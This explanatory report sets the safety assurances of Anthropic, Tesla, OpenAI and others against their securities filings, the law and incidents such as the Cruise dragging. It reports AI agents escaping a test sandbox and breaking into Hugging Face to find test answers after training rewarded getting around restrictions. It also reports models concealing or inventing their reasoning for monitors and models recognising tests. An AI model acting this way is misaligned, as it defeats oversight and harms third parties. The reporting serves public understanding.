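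Anthropic was franker with investors than with the public about the limits of its safety tests. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned and issued a public warning, the company defended its safeguards by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. Reuters reporters saw a draft of its prospectus that same month. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that models may know when they are being tested, which is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In the October version, Anthropic added that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline", because they are getting better at concealing their objectives. These limits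 don't make the tests useless, but the public defence alone would have given readers more confidence in them than the draft did.

In the draft, Anthropic was also less sure that safety helps its business than Amodei had been in December 2025. He argued then that the company had succeeded commercially because it built safe AI, since businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). In the draft, Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending unclear, though it said it believed the market would reward trustworthy AI. Wang and Soni add that safety work received roughly 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing in one July week that the company sampled.

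When the shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its models were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But in its draft prospectus, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier, and said new models drive revenue. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the full filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Investors won't know whether caution or the pace of releases matters more to the company until a safety problem delays one of its models and a rival releases one.

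Anthropic has sometimes been at least as gloomy in public as in its filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Thezvi complains that the filing mentions extinction only briefly and plays down the danger.

Before Anthropic's IPO filing appeared, The State of AI, a small news site, predicted that lawyers would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. Much of the filing does describe it that way. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and new rules that "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else.

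Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This weakens Jensen Huang's argument that existing liability law is enough.

Anthropic also disclosed the risks of its own spending. It had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that customers mostly pay for what they use, while many computing costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave Anthropic short of cash and at risk of default. Shareholders worried about wasted capital will learn more from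 those figures than from an executive's opinion on whether AI is a bubble.

### Tesla's two annual reports

Tesla publishes its optimism and its warnings in separate documents. According to Tesla Mag (2026), the annual report that Tesla sent to shareholders in October 2026 has a full-page quotation from Elon Musk about an age of incredible abundance, opposite a picture of the Optimus robot. The risk factors are on pages 12 to 27 of Tesla's *Annual Report on Form 10-K for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026), the report that listed companies file with the SEC.

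Tesla has warned investors in its 10-K that its success with robots depends on whether it can apply what it learned from training neural networks and buy or develop the parts. This is much more cautious than Musk's forecast that robots will take over virtually all physical work. Both statements can be honest, because Musk was describing a future he thinks likely and Tesla's lawyers were listing ways it might not happen. But few people who watch Musk on stage will read the 10-K, and under American law its warnings can protect Tesla even if they don't.

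### How US law treats optimism

A false statement can make a company liable to investors only if it is *material*. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), information is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of information available. For an event that may never happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter. At its offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, including employees' share awards. A 1 percent chance of an accident that destroyed the company would be an expected loss of $15 billion, which most investors would want to know about.

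Vague optimism, which lawyers call *puffery*, usually fails this test because it is too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. Hewlett-Packard promoted its ethical standards while its chief executive was breaking them, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that its ethics code was an aspiration and hadn't misled investors. An American court would probably take the same view of Masayoshi Son's description of superintelligence as "a colleague and a partner".

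Companies take a bigger legal risk when they make specific claims than when they give vague assurances. Before an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010, the coal producer Massey Energy had told investors that its accident rate was better than the industry's. A judge let the investors' lawsuit proceed, and Massey's new owner agreed to pay $265 million to settle it. The potential cost of a false specific claim is a reason to give somewhat more weight to a company that publishes figures.

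#### The safe harbour for forecasts

Congress gave forecasts legal protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. If a company labels a statement as a forecast and gives meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, investors generally can't win a lawsuit over it. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. An executive giving a speech can refer listeners to a written document instead of reading out all the warnings.

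Before Elon Musk forecast 20 or 30 billion humanoid robots at Tesla's 2024 shareholder meeting, the company's general counsel told shareholders that the coming statements about the business were predictions and that results "could materially differ". He referred them to the risks in Tesla's latest filings. He also said that the forecasts "should not be relied on hereafter" and that Tesla had no duty to update them, according to Teslarati's transcript.

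The safe harbour covers forecasts but not claims about the past or present. At the same meeting, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said that Teslas using driver assistance in 2023 had one accident per 5.64 million miles, against one per 670,000 miles for American vehicles generally. If those figures had been false, the disclaimer wouldn't have protected Tesla. The safe harbour also applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act against a misleading forecast.

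A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Facebook warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so, and in 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over the warning. AI companies therefore have a legal reason to disclose past incidents as well as possible ones. Anthropic's prospectus describes how Chinese state-sponsored hackers manipulated its coding tool in 2025 to attack roughly 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases.

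A forecast isn't fraud just because it proves badly wrong. In mid-2025 Musk said Tesla would probably offer driverless rides to half the American population by the end of the year. Tesla ended the year with about 30 robotaxis in Austin, most of which sat idle most of the time and still carried safety monitors, according to finanzen.net's *Tesla-Aktie im Fokus*. To win a lawsuit over that forecast, investors would normally have to show that Musk didn't believe it. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a shareholder lawsuit over Tesla's earlier claims about self-driving, partly because many of the statements were about future plans.

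#### Why an IPO is different

Congress left IPOs out of the safe harbour for forecasts. People who buy shares in an IPO can't compare the prospectus with years of public filings, so they depend on it more than investors in an established company do. Under the Securities Act of 1933, they can sue the company over a material falsehood in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. Courts may still excuse a forecast that comes with specific warnings, under an older rule developed by judges.

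Anthropic therefore had a strong legal reason to list everything that might go wrong. A careless company would have the same reason, so the warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic is unusually honest. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

Both companies faced the same rules, so the law can't explain the whole difference between Anthropic's 93 pages and SpaceX's 38. But page count is a poor measure of candour. Anthropic also had to explain an unusual structure in which its founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, while a trust elects most of the board.

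The SEC doesn't vouch for what a company says in its prospectus, so investors have to decide for themselves whether to believe it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has a notice on its cover saying that no regulator has approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate, and that it is a crime to claim otherwise.

### When companies exaggerate what AI does

The SEC has brought cases over exaggerated AI claims that it could check against a company's existing products. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which sells voice-ordering systems to drive-through restaurants. Presto had said its AI removed the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that most orders still needed human help. The SEC ordered Presto not to break the law again but imposed no fine. The year before, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined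 $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI.

Claims about the future of AI are much harder to challenge. Huang's claim that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 was an opinion that nobody could prove false in time for a useful lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis. A television interview is not a registration statement, but other rules against fraud apply.

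People who aren't investors have to sue under laws other than securities law. A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other AI developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Good disclosure doesn't answer that complaint, because a company can warn its shareholders about a danger without making anyone safer.

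### Measuring investors' reaction to a speech

Researchers use an event study to estimate how investors responded to a piece of news. They first look at how a company's shares moved with the wider market before the event, then use that relationship to predict the return on the day. The difference is the *abnormal return*:

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

predicted return = α + (β × market return)

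Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market doesn't move, and β is how much the share tends to move with the market. If β is 2, a 1 percent fall in the market predicts a 2 percent fall in the share, before adding α.

Tesla's 2026 meeting began at 3 p.m. Texas time on 3 December, just as regular trading ended in New York, so investors' first full session to react was on 4 December. The share price barely moved that evening, then fell 3.3 percent the next day to $410.65 in a weak market, according to *Tesla Aktie nach der Hauptversammlung*. The abnormal part of the fall depends on the market's return and Tesla's β. The table shows it for some illustrative values, with α set to zero.

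| Market return | β | Predicted return for Tesla | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1% | 1.5 | −1.5% | −1.8% |
| −1% | 2 | −2.0% | −1.3% |
| −2% | 1.5 | −3.0% | −0.3% |
| −2% | 2 | −4.0% | +0.7% |

Investors could have been disappointed or slightly pleased, depending on the values. The period measured also matters, because Tesla's shares rose 2.7 percent over the full week.

Even an exact abnormal return wouldn't show what investors thought of Musk's promises. Many investors wanted news about a possible merger with SpaceX, and Denholm said only that there was progress but no agreement. SpaceX's shares fell 4.9 percent on 4 December, so the merger may explain part of Tesla's fall. *特斯拉股东会实录* (史, 2026) reports that Tesla now aims to produce Optimus in volume in the fourth quarter of 2027, and other investors may have reacted to that timetable. Tesla had also promised abundance in its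 annual report six weeks earlier, and an event study can detect a reaction only to new information.

Share prices also move a lot for no obvious reason. If Tesla's abnormal returns typically varied by 2.5 percentage points from day to day, a single speech would have to move the share price by about 5 percent before a researcher could confidently distinguish its effect from chance. Across 100 unrelated speeches, an average effect of about 0.5 percent would be enough.

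### What studies of many companies have found

Studies of many companies suggest that upbeat language can raise share prices, at least for a while. Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014), in *Tone Management*, compared the tone of companies' earnings announcements with what their finances seemed to justify. On average, shares in unusually upbeat companies did better at first but worse over the next two quarters, as investors were slow to notice that the extra optimism tended to precede weaker profits.

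During the internet boom, a company could raise its share price by changing its name. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) examined companies that switched to internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Their shares gained about 74 percent more than expected over the ten days around the announcement, regardless of how much business the companies did online. An AI company's share price could similarly rise after a confident speech, even if the speech contained no useful information for investors.

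Investors seem to pay attention to warnings in company filings. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that share prices reflected what they disclosed. Risk factors therefore inform investors, even though much of the wording is standard.

The three studies concern profits, fashionable names and business risks in general. None tested whether an executive's assurance that AI is safe changes a share price, or whether investors who buy after such an assurance trust the company more.

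### The autumn fall and the bubble question

Son told SoftBank's shareholders in June that calling AI a bubble was "an insult", and a few months later AI shares fell sharply. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Son's dismissal evidently didn't stop investors from selling, but there is no reason to think it caused them to sell. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reports that investors were worried about how companies were paying for AI, what it would earn, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

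Prices can drop because investors were too optimistic before, because they are too pessimistic now, or because something really has changed, so the fall doesn't prove that AI was a bubble. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investment manager quoted by Moran, thought investors might be moving from companies that supply computing to companies that produce results with it.

Anthropic's listing fits that explanation fairly well. The company priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had announced eight days earlier. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, up 17 percent, even though American share indexes hit seven-month lows that day, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

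So investors paid more than Anthropic first asked, after it warned them that AI might end humanity. But a first-day gain of 17 percent is ordinary. By Ritter's count, American IPOs since 1980 have gained nearly a fifth on average, largely because banks tend to set the price low. Some buyers also lost money that day. People who bought at the opening price of $111.50 were down about 13 percent by the close. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings, or whether buyers read the warnings as a sign of danger, as legal routine, or as evidence of how powerful the product was.

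### Why a share price doesn't measure trust in safety

A share price reflects the profits investors expect and the risk that the company won't earn them. In December 2026, Tesla's share price was 193 times its expected annual earnings per share, which implies that investors were counting on profits far larger than the roughly $8.4 billion they expected in the near term. Investors who paid that price were probably betting on robotaxis and robots, but they may have had no opinion about whether the robots would be safe around children.

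Share prices can also fall when a company makes its products safer, because safety measures can reduce profit. If a developer delayed a model for six months to fix a dangerous flaw, the public might trust the developer more, but its shares might fall because of the lost sales. If a company cut its safety spending, its shares could rise, at least until something went wrong.

Prices are least informative about the largest risks. Thezvi points out that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds would perform identically. Suppose an investor expects a share to be worth $120 in a year and a government bond $105, unless AI wipes out humanity, which would make both worthless. If the investor's estimate of that risk rises from 1 to 20 percent, the share's expected value falls from $118.80 to $96 and the bond's from $103.95 to $84. The share's expected value is still about 14 percent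 higher than the bond's, so the investor has no financial reason to sell the share and buy the bond.

A 20 percent chance of an accident that ruined only the developer would also cut the share's expected value to $96, but it would leave the bond's at $105, so the investor would want to switch to the bond. A share price can therefore fall when investors fear a lawsuit, a ban or a faulty product, as CrowdStrike's did after its bad software update. Harm to people who can't make the company pay, such as workers who lose their jobs to its products, will affect the price much less.

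## What happened when events tested the assurances

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked another company. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Both companies had given people reason to think that such things wouldn't happen. Cases like these show how companies lose trust and what they do afterwards, but they are a poor guide to how often assurances fail, because assurances that prove true rarely make the news.

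### OpenAI's escaped agents

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of them got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. When OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible, it still described its test environment as "highly isolated".

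The agents were active on Hugging Face's computers between 11 and 13 July. According to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, then told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. That was quick, but Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and announced it. OpenAI was therefore admitting its part in a known attack, which takes less candour than revealing an unknown one.

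Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done so that independent researchers could investigate. OpenAI promised a technical report and asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, to assess the incident and publish their own findings.

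The technical report OpenAI published on 26 August was much less flattering than the July statement. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, and that the agents had broken into some of the company's own systems.

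OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signs could have led to a faster response. The phrase is a little generous, since OpenAI's staff had the warnings at the time. Still, the report helped outsiders understand what had gone wrong. In July the attack looked mostly like unexpected behavior by the models, but by the end of August it was also clear that people had missed chances to stop it. A reader could reasonably conclude that OpenAI was both more honest and worse at supervising its models than they had assumed. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, welcomed the transparency but thought real trust in the company's people would be better.

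OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, Astra. Sam Altman said "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that about two weeks later, OpenAI announced it would soon release Astra widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. A delay of that length has some downside for a company, but a careless rival under public pressure might accept it too. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI rather than rely on the company's own account.

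#### Did the attack change opinion?

No pollster appears to have published figures for trust in OpenAI just before and just after the attack. The closest evidence is Reuters/Ipsos polling about AI in general, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 4 points, so the rise may not be real.

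Even if the change in opinion was real, the attack is only one possible cause. By 20 September, when the poll ended, Americans had also heard an Anthropic researcher's warning and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Opinion had already been getting worse for some time. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), the share of Americans who didn't trust AI at all rose by 9 points to 36 percent between August 2025 and May 2026. Semafor reports that in a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, nearly four in ten respondents thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Gallup and Bentley published the survey days after OpenAI's admission, so most respondents had probably answered before they could have heard about it.

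The attack may have had little effect on polls because many people, including most participants in Engagious's August focus groups, had missed the news.

### A resignation from Anthropic

*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". On 8 September one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself.

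Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares in the company. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he pointed out that he therefore had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of Anthropic's models. Because he gave up those shares by resigning, his warning is harder to dismiss as marketing, though he still held shares in OpenAI. His decision is evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right.

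He also accused Anthropic of less than his posts might suggest. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he worried that it would eventually have to cut corners if the race continued. He doubted that any company could keep a promise like Anthropic's under that much pressure.

Several people at Anthropic agreed with Coxon's accusation, although companies usually deny accusations, apologise or say nothing. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent. Amodei then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and published his essay on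 slowing down.

The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, concluded that Amodei and Coxon had disagreed about whether to keep building, but never really about the facts. Amodei's response may have made him look honest, but it was not much comfort to anyone who wanted Anthropic to stop. The experiments on apology and denial don't help predict how people would react to such a response, because none tested a company that accepts an accusation and carries on.

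By 13 September, paddo reports, people had viewed Coxon's posts 169 million times, 28 times the figure for an earlier safety resignation at OpenAI. That shows how much attention the posts got, but some viewers probably dismissed what he said. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll later that month, 55 percent of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad, but there is no comparable figure from before he resigned. Nobody appears to have measured whether people trusted Anthropic less. Investors weren't frightened off, since they paid more for its shares in November than the company had first asked.

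### Doubts inside the companies

On the day those shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe. Five days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some of the models had apparently hidden their reasoning or invented an innocent version of it for the people monitoring them.

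Readers can't check what anonymous employees say, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Two dozen people are also a small fraction of the two companies' staff. But they had seen models that the public hasn't, and Anthropic had already published some evidence that supports what they said. In August, Anthropic decided not to release an internal model called Model 2, which seemed more powerful than Mythos, though the company wasn't slowing development generally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

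Holding models back is consistent with Amodei's promise. That promise will face a harder test when Anthropic wants to release one of them and its own staff still object. Employees told Mills that they expected executives to choose profit over safety, and several thought executives were out of touch with the danger. Better test results wouldn't remove this doubt, because it is about integrity and benevolence.

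An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The attack on Hugging Face is an example, because the model that did most of the damage was an OpenAI research prototype that the company never intended to release. Anthropic added that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. If outsiders could confirm how long the delay lasted and what it cost, that would be better evidence than either company's assurance.

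Politicians reacted within hours. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time that morning, before regular trading opened. The timing suggests a connection, but AI shares had already been falling for weeks. No before-and-after poll measured the effect on public trust.

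### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

AI software is so new that most of these cases are still unresolved, but the case of Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by the carmaker General Motors (GM), has ended. In July 2023, Cruise ran full-page newspaper advertisements with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

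A human driver had caused the first collision, so Cruise might have kept some public sympathy by describing everything that followed. But the company left the dragging out of its first accounts. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It found that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

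Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, gave a somewhat kinder account. It found that employees had tried to show officials the full video, sometimes over a bad internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, over incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 it also admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a further $500,000.

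Cruise's chief executive resigned the month after the crash, and the company soon cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited cost and competition. Losing the permits made both problems worse, but GM might eventually have stopped the funding even if Cruise had been candid from the start.

Cruise lost the trust of regulators, whose permission it needed. The effect on the public is less clear. In the American Automobile Association's annual survey, the share of drivers who were afraid of fully self-driving cars was 68 percent in early 2023 and 66 percent a year later, after the crash. The survey had no question about Cruise, so people may have trusted the company less without changing their minds about the technology.

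Cruise is famous partly because officials found out what it had hidden, so its example doesn't show how often hiding bad news ruins a company. Suppose that 50 companies hide part of an accident, and that regulators catch ten of them and shut them down. Anyone who studies the known cases will find that every company failed, but the true failure rate is 20 percent because the other 40 were never caught. The example of Cruise is a good reason for regulators to demand full records, but weaker evidence that companies will volunteer them out of self-interest.

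### Waymo's records and Tesla's zero

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes much more about its crashes than Cruise did. It lists them by city and severity and gives the number of miles its cars have driven. Anyone can download the data and match the crashes to reports that robotaxi companies must file with the federal regulator.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used these records to compare 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse, and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, so they had an interest in the result, and they had to estimate how many minor crashes human drivers never report. But critics can repeat the calculation with different assumptions, which makes Waymo's record a demonstration.

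At Tesla's meeting in December 2026, Elon Musk said the company wasn't aware of anyone being injured while using its robotaxis. In July, Tesla's head of AI had told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). That claim was vaguer than Musk's because Tesla decided which incidents counted as notable.

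The July figure was also too small to be very informative. Robyn Denholm gave shareholders a figure in 2024 of about one accident per 670,000 miles for American vehicles. The table shows how often a fleet with exactly that accident rate would have no accidents by luck.

| Miles driven | Accidents expected at the average rate | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| 380,000 | 0.6 | 57% |
| 1 million | 1.5 | 22% |
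| 3 million | 4.5 | 1% |
| 6.5 million | 9.7 | 0.006% |

A fleet no safer than the average American car would have a better than even chance of driving 380,000 miles without an accident. By December, Tesla's case was potentially much stronger, because its robotaxis had driven 10 million miles. 史 reports that Tesla's own safety report lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Injuries are rarer than accidents, so having none is a little less impressive than it looks in the table. Still, zero injuries over several million miles would be good evidence that the cars are safer than average, if the record is complete.

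But the report covers only 22 January to 18 October 2026. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it. Tesla reported to the federal regulator at least one injury from a crash in Austin that July. Musk's statement could still be true if he meant only rides without a monitor, or if the injured person wasn't a passenger. But a listener would naturally take him to mean the whole service. Tesla also had the regulator withhold its descriptions of the 2025 crashes, so outsiders couldn't judge who was at fault.

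There doesn't seem to be any research on whether Waymo's openness has made people trust it more, or whether Tesla's secrecy has harmed the company.

### Anthropic's refusal

Early in 2026, Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company out of defence work. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

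The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. People who fear that governments will misuse AI might find the same ability reassuring.

Few careless companies would give up a large customer and fight the government in court over how it uses their product, so the refusal was a costly signal. On 27 February the Trump administration moved against Anthropic, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Some evidence of how the public responded comes from Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. It found that American downloads of Claude rose 37 percent that day and another 51 percent the next, roughly doubling in two days. Deletions of ChatGPT rose 295 percent in a single day.

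These figures measure behaviour unusually directly, but they have several possible explanations. The dispute gave Claude a great deal of free publicity, and some people may have downloaded it out of curiosity. Others may have wanted to punish OpenAI more than to reward Anthropic. Anthropic had also advertised at the Super Bowl earlier that month. The 295 percent rise in deletions may also represent fewer people than it suggests, because very few people delete a popular app on a normal day.

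The surge also didn't make Anthropic widely trusted. In Morning Consult's tracking that spring, most Americans still had no opinion of the company. People who change apps because of a dispute with the Pentagon are probably younger and more interested in politics than most.

In the same week that it defied the Pentagon, Anthropic loosened one of its safety rules. It narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might cause a catastrophe, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The first decision was about what customers may do with Claude and the second was about what Anthropic may build, so they don't contradict each other. But someone who downloaded Claude because Anthropic seemed to put principle before business might have been less impressed by the second.

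### Data centres and the midterm elections

People who never use AI can still act on what they think of the companies behind it, most directly by opposing a data centre planned nearby. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, that October after residents objected. Three months later it promised that its data centres wouldn't raise local people's electricity bills.

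The promise hasn't obviously calmed people. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, carried out about nine months later, roughly two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed one in their own community, The Pulse of NH reports. Opposition might have been higher without the promise, and no one seems to have compared towns where a company made such a promise with similar towns where it didn't. Blocked projects are also an imperfect measure of distrust, because a resident can believe what a company says about electricity and still not want the noise. A project that opponents appear to have delayed may also be waiting for a grid connection.

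In the November 2026 midterm elections, the AI industry's campaign groups, including Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, did poorly, while groups that favour stronger safety rules did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). But Transformer also judged that AI had decided few contests apart from some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and many candidates' results therefore had little to do with who paid for their advertising.

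A group's success rate also depends on which races it enters. A group that backs safe incumbents will win most of its contests, while one that spends heavily in close races will lose many, even if its money helps. To measure the effect of the money, researchers would need to compare candidates of the same party in similar districts, with and without the industry's support.

The results don't show that voters rejected AI companies' money either, because AI developers helped fund both sides. Anthropic had helped pay for the campaign for stronger safeguards.
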